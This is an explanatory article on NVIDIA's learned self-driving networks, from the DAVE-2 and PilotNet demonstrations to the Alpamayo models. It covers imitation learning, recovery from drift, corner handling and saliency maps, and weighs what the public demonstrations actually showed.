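# Learned self-driving in rain, in darkness and on unmarked roads, and what demonstrations of it prove

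## What the demonstrations showed, and the basic terms

A self-driving car uses a computer to do some or all of the driving. In the classical design, the computer runs a modular system, in which separate parts detect lanes and other vehicles, locate the car on a map, plan a path and operate the controls. Engineers decide what each part passes to the next. An end-to-end driving policy replaces these parts with one trained neural network that turns sensor input, such as a camera image, into a steering command or a path. Engineers can train such a network by imitation learning, in which they record what human drivers do in many situations and adjust the network until its output is close to what the drivers did.

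In 2016 and early 2017, the American chip maker NVIDIA gave three public demonstrations of cars steered by a network of this type. The cars drove in rain and in the dark, around hard corners, on roads without painted lines and past construction cones. The demonstrations were interesting largely because a system that starts by looking for lane markings has trouble in several of these situations. NVIDIA called the network DAVE-2 in the spring of 2016 and was using the name PilotNet by that autumn. BB8, which also appears in reports from the time, is the name of a test car.

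### Why use a single network?

In *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, the NVIDIA paper on DAVE-2, Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016) wanted to avoid programming the recognition of lane markings, guard rails and other cars, and then writing "if, then, else" rules about them. They also expected an end-to-end network to drive better, because training adjusts every step toward the final steering command. The designer of a modular system instead optimises intermediate results, such as finding lane lines, that were chosen because they are easy for people to interpret. The paper includes no comparison with a modular system, so the claim of better driving is a prediction.

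In *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments*, a later account from inside the project, Bojarski, Chen and colleagues (2020) argued that an interface designed by hand can lose information the next stage needs. Their example was a highway bridge near their office in New Jersey. They thought hand-written rules could handle one stretch of it but would probably fail 50 metres further on, where road crews had repeatedly patched the surface. They also conceded the main argument for hand-written rules, which is that engineers can state them in plain language, whereas nobody can fully trace how a large network arrives at its output.

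The idea was old by then. In 1989 Dean Pomerleau at Carnegie Mellon University built ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle in a Neural Network), a tiny network with 30 internal units that took in low-resolution images and coarse range-finder readings. NVIDIA's engineers credit it with showing that a trained network could steer a car on public roads. DAVE followed in 2003 and 2004, as a six-month project funded by DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department. It was a model car 50 centimetres long with two cameras, and its network learned from hours of human driving by remote control. DAVE could drive tens of metres through a building site littered with debris, but in complex surroundings it crashed about every 20 metres on average. DARPA still thought the result good enough to justify a larger research programme. In 2015 two of DAVE's builders, Urs Muller and Beat Flepp, joined NVIDIA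 to try the method on real cars.

### Spring 2016: the Lincoln

In February 2016, Muller and Flepp's group received a Lincoln MKZ modified so that a computer could steer it. They fitted cameras and tested the car on private roads around their office. The next day they tried it on a twisting, badly paved public road, and the day after that on a trip to a restaurant, with a few interventions. An intervention, also called a disengagement, is a takeover by the human safety driver.

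NVIDIA first showed the system in public that spring, at its GPU Technology Conference in San Jose. *NVIDIA Self-Driving Car Learns How to Become a Better Driver* (Crowe, 2016) reports that in the first 32 seconds of the film, the car ran over traffic cones, nearly hit some rubbish bins and got confused by several roads, and humans often had to intervene. After 3,000 miles of learning, it handled the roads and the rain much better. eWeek's report of the keynote gives the same mileage and adds that the car also handled highways and dirt roads.

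The mileage roughly fits the 2016 paper. NVIDIA had recorded about 72 hours of human driving by 28 March, and its separate test recordings covered 100 miles in about three hours. At that average speed, 72 hours of driving would cover about 2,400 miles. The contrast between the two halves of the film is therefore fair evidence that a modest amount of data made a large difference. But it is hard to judge from the film how often the improved car still failed, because NVIDIA chose the clips and viewers cannot know how many attempts each one took.

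### September 2016: the film of BB8

On 28 September 2016 Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, presented a second film at the conference's European edition. In *GTC Europe 2016*, a live blog of the keynote, Cutress (2016) reported him saying that BB8 had learned by imitation to stay in the middle of the lane, to follow "a road in the dark" and not to drive over bushes. According to NVIDIA's written description of the film, reproduced in VoiceTube's *Nvidia BB8* (2021), NVIDIA had programmed no explicit object detection, mapping, path planning or control components into the car. The car got through a construction site without a cone detector and along an overgrown road without a vegetation detector, and it needed only "about twenty example runs driven by humans at different times of the day". One clip showed a car that NVIDIA had trained only on California roads driving itself in New Jersey.

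Some press reports made these claims stronger. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia demonstrates self-driving car that learned entirely from watching humans* (2016) reported that the car had learned how to drive from only 20 runs. In NVIDIA's description, the sentence about the runs directly follows the construction site and the overgrown road, so it most naturally means that 20 runs were enough for scenes like those. Learning to drive at all from 20 runs would be surprising, given that DAVE-2 had used 72 hours of recordings a few months earlier. The Next Web's *Nvidia’s AI learns to drive by watching humans* (2016) said that the car "performed flawlessly" on the New Jersey drive, though Gizmodo Australia noticed that BB8 flattens a traffic cone in the video.

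The California claim is also consistent with the 2016 paper, in which most of the road data comes from central New Jersey, with highway recordings from Illinois, Michigan, Pennsylvania and New York. The paper describes the DAVE-2 network of April 2016, which drove mostly in the area where most of its training data was collected. The California claim concerns a different network, shown in one clip of the September film. Because that network was trained in California, its drive in New Jersey gives some evidence of how it handles new places, while DAVE-2's driving there gives little. It is hard to say how much evidence the California network's drive gives, since neither NVIDIA paper describes that network, its training set or its interventions.

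The "no object detection" claim covers the drives in the September film and cannot safely be extended to everything NVIDIA did under the name BB8. According to Cutress's notes, Huang used the same keynote to introduce software for carmakers with three neural networks, including PilotNet. In that software, the computer checks PilotNet's proposed action against a grid of free and occupied space around the car, so it is a modular system with a learned driver inside it. Soon afterwards, Huang wrote in *The Intelligent Industrial Revolution* that NVIDIA had brought all of its capabilities together in BB8, which is hard to reconcile with a car that has no object detection. A later NVIDIA post describes BB8 on a California highway route with object detection and all-round perception on board, so the car probably ran different software on different days.

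### January 2017: rides in Las Vegas

At the Consumer Electronics Show (CES) in January 2017, hundreds of passengers rode in the back of NVIDIA's Lincoln and an Audi Q7 on a temporary closed course, according to the 2020 account. *We Drive Deep-Learning Audi at CES 2017* (2017), a Cars.com report, describes two long corners joined by an S-shaped curve, with some loose gravel. The course also had stretches of grass, and movable obstacles stood in for construction work. The Audi relied on one two-megapixel front camera, according to Wheels.ph's *“Autoficial” intelligence* (2017).

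After two laps, someone put a large construction barrier in the Audi's path, and the car steered round it without difficulty. The Cars.com reporter noted that only hours earlier the Lincoln had needed to brake hard to avoid leaving the same course.

Audi's manager for connected vehicles said that the Q7 had learned nothing until four days before the rides. That figure covers only the training for this track. The Drive's *Nvidia is Teaching Audi’s Autonomous Cars How to Drive* (2017) reported that the method had taken NVIDIA 18 months of internal research. In the same article, Danny Shapiro, NVIDIA's senior director of automotive, insisted that nobody had programmed the car to follow a specific course. This was true in the sense he meant, and the barrier test supports him. But NVIDIA's engineers had tuned the network with recordings from the demonstration course, and had to retrain it on site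 when the weather and the fencing changed. The rides show that a network can learn one small track quickly and handle some rearrangement of it. Engadget's *Audi and NVIDIA give an AI a crash course in driving* (2017) praised the display but called it "only a very small part of an autonomous driving system".

### Who was driving?

In the 2016 version, the network only steered. In the forum thread on NVIDIA's *End-to-End Deep Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, someone who appears to be a member of the team confirmed that each steering decision used only the current camera frame, and that the car's adaptive cruise control set the speed. Adaptive cruise control, here the standard consumer feature, holds a chosen speed and slows the car behind a vehicle in front. The network could not brake, so when the Lincoln stopped short at CES, a human or some other part of the car must have braked.

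The network learned to follow the road it was already on, which is a narrower skill than "driving" suggests. Bojarski and colleagues trained DAVE-2 only on recordings in which the human driver was keeping to a lane. Their often-quoted figure, that the network steered for 98 percent of the driving time on a typical local trip, excludes lane changes and turns from one road into another. Early PilotNet could not plan a route or begin a turn, so a person took over at intersections.

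A person also sat ready to take control. In 2020 Bojarski and colleagues wrote that all their tests had an alert safety driver. Some reports from the time give a different impression. Gizmodo Australia described BB8 as a car "with no driver inside", and Nvidia and Audi promised rides in an Audi with no one behind the wheel, in a press release reprinted as Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *NVIDIA, AUDI Partner to Put World’s Most Advanced AI Car on Road* (2017). The press release and the 2020 statement can both be true if the engineers' rule covered their own Lincoln but not Audi's car on its closed track.

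That person's presence separates driver assistance from driverless operation. Driver assistance requires a human to supervise and be able to take over at any time. In driverless operation, no human on board is responsible for driving, so the system has to deal with its own failures. NVIDIA's 2016 drives on public roads were driver assistance, although the driver's seat looked empty in the coverage. In a 2017 blog post on PilotNet for technical readers, NVIDIA called the first results good but said that "major improvements are still required" before such a system could drive without human intervention.

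Any claim that a car can drive itself also depends on where and when it drives. A system's operational design domain is the set of roads, weather, light and speeds in which it is meant to work. The 2016 paper does not define this domain precisely, but it mentions highways and local and residential roads in sunny, cloudy and rainy conditions. By 2020 the group had focused its measurements on divided highways with limited access and excluded places where highways split or merge, so those figures do not show how well the system drives on residential streets.

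### What NVIDIA filmed and what it published

The evidence is stronger for some of the five difficult conditions than for others. NVIDIA's engineers made claims about some of them in a paper, but for others the public had only a film or a ride as evidence.

| Condition | Public showing | 2016 paper | 2020 paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | Film of spring 2016 | In the training data; a general claim that the car operates in rain | Heavy rain on parts of one long highway trip |
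| Darkness | BB8 film, September 2016 | Night driving in the training data only | Night driving on parts of the same trip |
| Hard corners | BB8 films; the CES course | Extra images of curves in training; no separate test | A short account of the twisting road near the office |
| Unmarked roads | Film of spring 2016; BB8 film; CES | Claimed outright, along with unpaved roads and parking lots | Example images of what guides the network there |
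| Construction sites | BB8 film; CES | Absent | The movable obstacles at CES; one example image with a front loader |

The best-known film of hard corners shows BB8 on Lombard Street, the San Francisco street known for its hairpin bends. Electronic Specifier's *NVIDA ‘BB8’ AI self-driving car goes for a spin* shared the film but gave no details beyond the car's computer. Unmarked roads have the strongest support of the five, because the engineers claimed the ability and also published images of the network's internal activity that show the outline of an unpaved road. But neither paper gives a failure rate for unmarked roads or any other row of the table. The 2016 results are totals over mixed driving, so a car that often failed in the rain could still do well on the total if little of the distance was wet.

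## How the network learned to steer, recover from drift and take hard corners

In all of these drives, DAVE-2 repeated one calculation 30 times a second, turning a picture of the road ahead into a single number for the steering.

### From a camera frame to a steering command

That number is the inverse turning radius, 1/r, where r is the radius in metres of the circle the car should be following at that moment. Bojarski and colleagues used 1/r in 2016 because the radius becomes infinite when a car drives straight, while the inverse passes smoothly through zero, from negative for left turns to positive for right turns. Because 1/r describes the turn rather than the position of the steering wheel, recordings from a Ford Focus could help train a network for a Lincoln.

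The camera frame enters the network in YUV format, as one grid of brightness values and two grids of colour values. The engineers did not explain this choice. Someone asked on NVIDIA's forum what advantage YUV had over ordinary red, green and blue values, since simple arithmetic converts one format into the other, but nobody answered. The network's first layer normalises the image by rescaling the pixel values with a rule that stays fixed during training.

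Five convolutional layers follow. Each slides small filters across the image, and each filter responds to a local pattern, such as an edge at a certain angle. The first three layers use 5-by-5-pixel filters and move them two pixels at a time, which roughly halves the image's width and height at each layer. The last two use 3-by-3-pixel filters and move them one pixel at a time. The result is 64 strips of 18 values, or 1,152 numbers. Three fully connected layers, in which every unit receives every value from the layer before, reduce these numbers to the single output 1/r.

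The network has about 27 million connections but only about 250,000 adjustable parameters, because each filter uses the same few parameters at every position in the image. Bojarski and colleagues designed the convolutional layers to extract useful features and the fully connected layers to act as the steering controller. They acknowledged that these two roles can't be separated exactly, since training adjusts all the layers together.

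The engineers labelled each stretch of their 72 hours of recordings by road type, weather and what the driver was doing, so that they could pick out the lane-keeping stretches. They sampled these at 10 frames a second, because a higher rate would have added nearly identical pictures. All 72 hours would have produced about 2.6 million frames at that rate, so the network started with fewer real images than that.

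Each frame came with a target, which was the 1/r that the driver was steering when the camera took it. Training then reduced the mean squared error:

error = average of (network's 1/r − target 1/r)²

Backpropagation calculates how much each parameter contributed to the error, then adjusts each one slightly to reduce the error.

A network trained to minimize squared error learns to average theMoves drivers make when they steer differently in the same place. If half of the drivers at a fork steer at −0.02 and the other half at +0.02, the output with the lowest average squared error is zero, which aims the car at the divider between the two roads. DAVE-2 mostly avoided this problem because its engineers had removed turns and lane changes from the data, but the problem returns when a car has to choose a route.

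Each decision also used only the current frame. A single frame can show where the car is in its lane and which way it is pointing, but not how fast it is going or whether the gap to the next car is closing. DAVE-2 could manage without this information only because cruise control handled speed.

### Why copying good driving is not enough

Attentive drivers stay near the middle of the lane, so nearly all of their recordings show the road from there. A network trained on these recordings will still make small errors, and when one puts the car a few centimetres to the side, the view differs slightly from anything in the data. The network's next output is then likely to be a little worse, and the car moves further out. This is distribution shift, a difference between the situations in the training data and those the car meets, and here the network's own steering causes it.

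Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, calculated how bad this can get. Suppose a policy makes a mistake with probability ε at each step, measured in the situations the human driver encountered. If mistakes had no effect on later steps, the policy would make about Tε of them over T steps. But a mistake can take the car somewhere the policy has no experience of, and in the worst case the policy then gets every remaining step wrong. A first mistake at step t would then lead to T − t more. Adding up ε(T − t) over all the steps gives about half of T²ε, which is within their general bound of T²ε on how much worse the policy can do than the driver.

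The two quantities differ greatly even over short periods. DAVE-2 made 600 decisions in 20 seconds. If it got one decision in 10,000 wrong, Tε would be 0.06, whereas T²ε would be 36.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, point out that researchers have constructed problems in which the cost does reach the larger figure, growing with the square of T. They also show that the outcome depends on how easy it is to recover from a mistake. Suppose a policy has error rate ε in the situations it gets itself into, and a single mistake adds at most u to the total cost when an expert takes over afterwards. The extra cost is then at most uTε. On an ordinary lane a competent driver can undo a drift of 10 centimetres within a second or two, so u is small. It would be much larger on a mountain road without a barrier.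 The theory also treats each decision as either right or wrong, while steering errors vary in size. So it explains why drift can grow, but it doesn't predict how often DAVE-2 would have left its lane.

Their remedy is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. The engineers first train a policy on the expert's driving, then let it drive, perhaps with the expert sharing control at first, and record the situations it gets into. The expert supplies the correct action for each situation, and the engineers add these examples to the old ones and retrain the policy on the whole collection. After enough rounds, the data covers the situations the policy's own mistakes lead to. Ross and colleagues prove that the extra cost then grows only in proportion to T, as long as recovery is easy and some policy of the chosen type can fit the combined data well.

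DAgger was tested on Super Tux Kart, a racing game, with a track that floats in space so that the kart can fall off. A simple linear controller chose the steering from images of 25 by 19 pixels. When it learned only from a human player's laps, more laps did not help, because they were all very similar and contained few examples of getting out of trouble. With DAgger, the controller almost never fell off after five rounds of training and never did after 15. Similarly, in a Super Mario game, a controller that had copied only the expert often got stuck against obstacles, because the expert always jumped well before reaching one and so never had to get away from it.

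The kart result suggests that more hours of good driving would not have solved the problem unless they contained something the earlier hours lacked, though neither game is much like a public road and a linear controller is far weaker than DAVE-2.

The drawback of using DAgger on a real car is that a half-trained network has to drift around the road while someone records what it should have done. NVIDIA's engineers created the off-course positions artificially instead.

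### Side cameras and altered images

The recording car had three cameras behind the windscreen. The left and right cameras recorded roughly what the centre camera would have seen if the car had been further to the left or right. In one of its first experiments, which Bojarski and colleagues described in 2020, the group stuck three sports cameras to a car with suction cups and trained a network to tell which camera had taken a picture. The network succeeded, so a single image contains enough information to reveal a sideways shift.

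The two side cameras provide only two shifts, so the engineers altered images by computer to simulate other shifts and all changes in the car's heading. Adding these altered copies to the training images, with corrected steering targets, is called augmentation. Dean Pomerleau had already done something similar for ALVINN.

Working out exactly how a photograph would look from a different camera position requires knowing how far away everything in it is. The engineers did not know these distances, so they assumed that everything below the horizon lies on flat ground and everything above it is infinitely far away. Under this assumption, if a camera h metres above the road moves d metres to the right, a point on the road n rows of pixels below the horizon moves n × d/h pixels to the left. The road close to the car therefore moves a long way in the image, while the horizon stays still. When the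 car rotates instead, every pixel moves sideways by about the same amount, including those on the horizon.

The flat-ground assumption is wrong for anything that rises above the road, so cars, poles, trees and buildings appear distorted. In 2016 Bojarski and colleagues wrote that these distortions were not a big problem for training. Three years later the group found that some networks had learned to exploit them.

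The engineers chose the size of each shift and rotation at random from a normal distribution with a mean of zero and twice the standard deviation they had measured in human drivers. In the 2020 report, the recording drivers typically deviated sideways by about 20 centimetres. If the drivers of 2016 were similar, most of the artificial shifts were smaller than 80 centimetres. The network would then have trained on many examples of ordinary drift but few of a car already halfway out of its lane.

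The engineers gave each altered image a new target, a steering command that would bring the car back to the desired position and heading within two seconds. No human had given these commands, so DAVE-2 learned its recoveries from a rule that its engineers had written. The popular description of a car that learned everything by watching people is therefore not entirely accurate, although the rule covers only how to return to a path, not what a road looks like.

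### The Husky test

Before the group had a car that a computer could steer, it tried this on a Husky, a four-wheeled robot that turns by running its left and right wheels at different speeds. The training data came from the Ford Focus, and the test took place on an off-road path near the office. At that point the augmented data contained sideways shifts but no rotations. The robot drifted off the path after a few tens of metres.

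The engineers suspected that the network could recover from being too far to one side but not from pointing in the wrong direction. They added rotated images with matching corrections, and the Husky then stayed on the path.

Training on shifts alone should fail because a car cannot recover from a shift without rotating. A car that is parallel to the road but too far to the right has to turn left to get back, which rotates its view of the road. A network that was never trained on rotated views has no reliable way to finish the manoeuvre.

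This was an informal experiment. Bojarski and colleagues describe a single path and do not say how many attempts they made, and they had to work out by trial and error how the robot's wheels should respond to a steering command meant for a car. Still, they had identified a particular fault before they changed the data, and the change addressed only that fault. Given the geometry, it would be surprising if the rotations had made no difference.

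### How much steering a correction needs

The corrections themselves are tiny. Suppose that the car is travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h), parallel to its lane but half a metre too far to one side. In two seconds it covers 30 metres. A car on a constant arc moves sideways by about x²/2r after x metres, so the arc it needs has

1/r = 2 × 0.5 / 30² ≈ 0.0011

which is a radius of 900 metres. At the end of this arc the car is in the middle of the lane, but it is pointing almost two degrees away from the direction of the road. If it then drove straight on, it would be a metre off on the other side two seconds later.

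To restore the heading as well, the car needs a second bend in the opposite direction. The simplest version has two equal bends of 15 metres. Each then has a radius of 450 metres, so 1/r is 0.0022 towards the lane centre in the first bend and 0.0022 away from it in the second. DAVE-2 produced only one number per frame, so it did not plan this pair of bends. Shifted images could teach it to begin the first bend, and rotated images to begin the second.

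The size of the correction also depends on speed. At 30 metres per second the car covers 60 metres in two seconds, and the single arc then needs only a quarter of the steering, about 0.0003. A reader on NVIDIA's forum asked how the network could find the right turning radius without knowing the speed, but nobody replied. A plausible answer is that a road's appearance partly indicates how fast people drive on it, so the network could learn a correction that suits the usual speed. It would then correct too sharply when the car was going unusually fast and too gently when it was going unusually slowly.

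### Hard corners

A bend with a radius of 20 metres requires a 1/r of 0.05, about 45 times the correction of 0.0011. In a car with 2.8 metres between its axles, the front wheels must turn about 8 degrees for the bend and less than 0.2 degrees for the correction. The same output has to be accurate at both scales.

Tight corners are also rare in the data. A quarter turn of this radius is about 31 metres long. At 5 metres per second it takes a little over six seconds and produces about 63 frames, compared with 36,000 in an hour of recording. On most of the other frames the correct steering value is close to zero, so a network could achieve a low average error by nearly always steering straight. Bojarski and colleagues therefore trained on a higher proportion of curves than the original driving contained, though they do not say how much higher.

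Extra curves probably helped most with gentle bends. Missing the 20-metre corner gives a squared error of 0.0025, which is large enough to influence training even if such corners are rare. Missing a highway curve of 900 metres' radius gives a squared error about 2,000 times smaller, which would barely add to the measured error. Yet a car that drives straight on through that curve is half a metre out of position after 30 metres, and after 60 metres it is two metres out, enough to take it out of its lane.

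Even with a perfect steering command, a car can fail to get round a corner if it is going too fast. A car moving at speed v on a circle of radius r needs a sideways acceleration of v²/r, which must come from the friction of its tyres. In the 20-metre corner, this is a comfortable 1.25 m/s² at 5 metres per second. At 15 metres per second it is 11.25 m/s², more than the acceleration of gravity and more than ordinary tyres can usually provide on a dry road. The correct steering command, 1/r, is 0.05 at both speeds. DAVE-2 did not control speed, and the cruise control responded to traffic but not to bends. Films of the car in tight corners are therefore evidence of how it steered at a speed that a person or another part of the system had chosen.

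### A narrow view with few pixels

The network also sees less of the road in a sharp corner. By the time of the 2020 report, PilotNet received a cropped image that was 53 degrees wide and began about 7.6 metres in front of the camera. This is ample on a straight road, but on a bend with a radius of 20 metres, the middle of the road leaves the side of the picture after about 18 metres. The network can then see only about 10 metres of the road's centre, and because it has no memory, it cannot use earlier frames to fill in the stretch closer to the car.

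The image was also coarse. Early versions of PilotNet used images of 209 by 65 pixels, or about four pixels per degree horizontally. Bojarski and colleagues note that the full moon would have been two pixels wide. A lane 3.5 metres wide would have been about eight pixels wide at 100 metres. A distant off-ramp is hardly visible at this resolution, and PilotNet's predicted path sometimes swerved just before one.

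Increasing the resolution of the whole image fivefold in both directions would require 25 times the computation, so the engineers increased it only in the distance. They cut a trapezoid out of the original image and reshaped it into a rectangle, so that each pixel at the top covered a much smaller area than each pixel at the bottom. After a search with 20 hours of training data and a check with 260 hours, they settled on an image of 209 by 113 pixels, which took 70 percent more computation. Its top rows had twice the usual horizontal resolution and eight times the vertical resolution.

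In NVIDIA's simulator, the new images increased the mean distance between failures, or the distance driven per required intervention, by about 50 percent. The engineers report that the real car also drove past splits without swerving, but they give no figures. This evidence supports their diagnosis that the ramp was not clear enough in the earlier images, but it does not rule out the other explanation, that the network had no instruction about which branch to take.

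Hecker, Dai and Van Gool (2018) noted in *End-to-End Learning of Driving Models with Surround-View Cameras and Route Planners* that a model without a destination can produce several very different directions at a fork and swing between them. They recorded 60 hours of driving in Switzerland with eight cameras and gave their model a planned route from a navigation system. The extra cameras helped it avoid failures in cities and at intersections, and the route helped especially with predicting the steering angle. A model probably needs both better pictures and a route, because even a sharp image of a fork does not show where the driver is going.

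### From a steering command to a path

By 2020 PilotNet produced a trajectory instead of a steering command. The trajectory was a list of 100 three-dimensional points spaced one metre apart, and a separate controller steered the car along them. Bojarski and colleagues give several reasons for the change. The same steering angle leads to different paths depending on the car, the road surface and the road's sideways slope, so a car steered by angle can drift from the lane centre even when the network's output is correct. A trajectory also shows where the car is going next, which a single angle does not, so it is much easier to combine with a map or a separate obstacle-detection system.

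The group trained PilotNet to predict seven paths at once so that it would not have to average two sensible paths into a bad one at a fork. One path stays in the lane, four cover the first and second halves of lane changes to the left and right, and two take the left and right branches of a split. An external navigation system chooses among them.

The engineers also changed the training targets. At first they trained the network on the path the human driver had taken. Combined with augmentation, this led to poor driving on real roads, so they replaced it with the centre of the lane as marked by human labellers. PilotNet still relied on people to choose the lane, but it no longer copied how they moved within it. The new targets had to be labelled very accurately. When the predicted path jittered from one frame to the next, the engineers traced the fault to mislabelled training data, and the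 path became steadier once they removed it.

The trajectory still did not specify the car's speed, because its points were spaced a metre apart and showed where the car should go but not when it should get there.

### Policies of 2025 and 2026

NVIDIA's newer Alpamayo models address these limitations. Tesla and Wayve also build end-to-end policies and may have made different choices. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), an NVIDIA paper, describes a vision-language-action model, a network that takes in images and text and produces text and movements. Its two front cameras address both of PilotNet's problems with vision. A wide camera with a 120-degree view covers bends, and a telephoto camera with a 30-degree view covers the road farther ahead. The model also receives the car's recent motion and a two-second history, and it can take navigation instructions.

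Its movements consist of 64 pairs of numbers, one pair for each tenth of a second. One number is the acceleration. The other is the curvature of the path, which is the same quantity as DAVE-2's 1/r. With a time step Δt, a simplified version of the calculation is:

new speed = old speed + acceleration × Δt

new heading = old heading + curvature × speed × Δt

Repeating these steps gives a path of about six seconds. The engineers had first tried to predict positions directly, but sensor noise often disturbed the training. Because the new output includes acceleration, the network can slow down for a bend, which DAVE-2 could not do.

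Alpamayo-R1 writes a short explanation before it produces a path. At an all-way stop, for example, it wrote that it was stopping because of the sign and had to let two other vehicles go first. NVIDIA prepared 700,000 video segments to teach it this, with explanations written partly by people and partly by other models. Each explanation had to name a definite decision from a fixed list, such as yielding or moving over within the lane. It could mention only causes visible before the decision, because explanations in earlier datasets had sometimes attributed a driver's action to something that happened afterwards.

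Imitation alone did not make these explanations reliable. The model could mention things that were not in the scene, or describe one action and plan another. NVIDIA therefore added reinforcement learning, in which the model produces several answers and training makes the better ones more likely. The training rewarded good explanations, agreement between explanation and path, and paths that were smooth, free of collisions and close to the human driver's. Agreement improved by 37 percent, which makes the text a better guide to what the car will do, although a matching explanation may still not cause the action.

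NVIDIA tested how much written reasoning improves driving. A model with half a billion parameters predicted six paths for each scene, and NVIDIA measured the average distance between the human driver's path and the closest of the six. Knowledge of the route reduced this distance from 1.00 to 0.85 metres for the basic model. Compared with further training on paths alone, adding written reasoning reduced it from 0.83 to 0.79 metres in ordinary scenes and from 0.99 to 0.87 metres in difficult ones. So in ordinary scenes the route made more difference than the reasoning. The measure is generous, because a car can follow only one of the six paths. In simulations of 75 difficult scenes, where the model's actions changed what it met next, the version with reasoning left the drivable area 35 percent less often than the version without it.

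NVIDIA's *Alpamayo 1.5* (2026) added support for navigation guidance and for different numbers of cameras. NVIDIA released the weights of its successor, Alpamayo 2 Super, on 5 August 2026, according to DataNorth's *NVIDIA releases Alpamayo 2 Super for autonomous driving* (2026). According to NVIDIA, the model has 34 billion parameters, can use seven cameras and sees all around the car. NVIDIA's *LLM Info* puts the model's training data at roughly 115,000 hours of video, about 1,600 times what DAVE-2 had.

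| | DAVE-2, 2016 | PilotNet, 2020 | Alpamayo-R1, 2025 | Alpamayo 2 Super, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras used for driving | One | One | Two | Up to seven |
| Memory | None | None | Two-second history | Four frames per camera |
| Output | 1/r | Seven paths | Explanation, then acceleration and curvature | Explanation and path |
| Speed | Cruise control | Not in the path | Set by the model | Set by the model |
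| Parameters | About 250,000 | Over 3 million, judging by its layer sizes | 0.5 to 7 billion | 34 billion |

These models have not eliminated the older problem of compounding errors. *Alpamayo-R1* calls end-to-end driving by imitation "brittle" in rare and dangerous situations, where there are few examples to learn from. Reinforcement learning partly provides the remedy that Ross and colleagues proposed, because the model receives feedback on its own outputs as well as on human driving. But in Alpamayo-R1 those outputs were short paths from recorded scenes, so training did not expose the model to the results of a long series of its own decisions. NVIDIA's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training* announced tools for training in simulations that do expose the model to those results.

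The gains from the newest model, Alpamayo 2 Super, look modest so far. On difficult recorded scenes, the best of its six paths was on average 0.911 metres from the human driver's, against 0.916 metres for a smaller Alpamayo 1.5 model. In simulation it scored 1.50 ± 0.13 against the smaller model's 1.37 ± 0.10, so the ranges overlap. NVIDIA intends Alpamayo 2 Super largely as a teacher from which developers can train compact models that fit on a car's computer, and its scores don't measure how well those compact models will drive.

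## Finding the road where no lines are painted

A country lane without markings still has visible edges where the asphalt meets the grass, and human drivers steer by them. NVIDIA did not label these edges for DAVE-2. In training, the network only had to match a steering command, so anything it learned about road edges had to come from that one number.

### How steering labels can teach road edges

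Suppose that one of the network's filters responds to the boundary between grass and asphalt. Let p be the distance in pixels between this boundary and its usual place in the image. When the car drifts towards the grass, p grows, and the target steering command turns the car back. To keep the example simple, let the correct command be k × p and the network's output w × p, where w is an adjustable parameter. Then

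error = (w − k)² × average of p²

which is smallest when w equals k. Backpropagation therefore moves w towards k, although no label mentions grass. The same happens with paint, kerbs, parked cars or anything else whose position in the image predicts the target. A crosswalk line that spans the road looks much the same whether the car is left or right of centre. It does not help to predict the steering, so giving it weight only adds to the error. The artificially shifted training images make the useful cues stand out more, because they move the road edge in the picture and change the target to match.

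A network trained only on roads with both a painted line and a grass edge may not learn to steer correctly by the grass alone. The two cues move together in the image, so the output is (w₁ + w₂) × p, where w₁ is the weight on the paint and w₂ is the weight on the grass. Any pair of weights that adds up to k gives zero error. If training happens to end with 0.8k on the paint and 0.2k on the grass, the network steers perfectly on every marked road but makes only a fifth of the needed correction on a road without paint.

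Recordings of unmarked roads prevent this, because on those roads the whole correction has to come from the grass. Bojarski and colleagues (2016) report that NVIDIA's recordings included two-lane roads without markings, residential streets with parked cars, and unpaved roads, but they do not say how many hours of each. A real network is also more flexible than this example and can use different cues in different images.

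The 2016 paper supports its claim about road edges with two pictures of activity in the network's first two layers. The activity traces the outline of an unpaved road but is mostly noise for a forest with no road. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a simple, untrained edge filter would also trace a track between two verges and produce a tangle of marks in a forest.

### The saliency method

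NVIDIA's engineers then built a tool that combines the activity of all the convolutional layers into a saliency map, a picture that marks the parts of an image which most influenced the network's output. Bojarski, Firner and colleagues (2016), in *VisualBackProp*, described the method and its theory. Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers a Car*, applied it to PilotNet. It works as follows:

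1. Each convolutional layer produces a stack of feature maps, one per filter, which record where the filter responded and how strongly. The method averages each stack into a single map.
2. It enlarges the averaged map of the last convolutional layer to the size of the map one layer closer to the image. In DAVE-2, this turns a strip of 18 values into a grid of 3 by 20. The enlargement spreads each value over all the positions from which the network had calculated it.
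3. It multiplies the enlarged map, point by point, by the averaged map of that earlier layer.
4. It enlarges the product and multiplies again, and repeats this until it reaches the input image.
5. It rescales the result to values between 0 and 1 and lays it over the camera picture.

The later layers respond mostly to what matters for the output but are coarse, while the early layers are sharp but respond to nearly everything. Multiplying their responses keeps only what is strong in both. Suppose an early layer responds to a grass edge with 0.8 and to a crosswalk with 0.9, and a later layer responds with 0.9 and 0.1. The products are 0.72 and 0.09, so the grass edge stays bright and the crosswalk almost disappears.

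The calculation took 2 milliseconds per image on a laptop graphics chip, about a twelfth of the time an established alternative needed. This was fast enough to show the results on a screen in the test car as it drove.

### Grass, parked cars and a construction vehicle

Bojarski and colleagues found that, on a marked road, the map highlighted the lane lines and the bases of other cars but left out a nearly horizontal crosswalk line. On a street with no painted lanes, it highlighted the parked cars that showed where the road ended. On a third road, it highlighted the grass at the edge. In similar examples that Bojarski and colleagues published in 2020, the lower parts of the parked cars matter. This makes sense because the base of a parked car is a better guide than its roof to where the free road surface ends.

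PilotNet marked the crosswalk less clearly than the lane lines, which is the best evidence in these pictures that it had learned something about roads. An ordinary edge detector would have marked both equally clearly. PilotNet had no labels for either, so the difference must come from how well each predicts steering.

In one picture from the monitor in the test car, the map highlights a partly hidden construction vehicle on the right side of the road. The engineers wrote that, as far as they knew, no such vehicle had been in the training data, particularly in that pose. They concluded that PilotNet learns to recognise "atypical vehicle classes".

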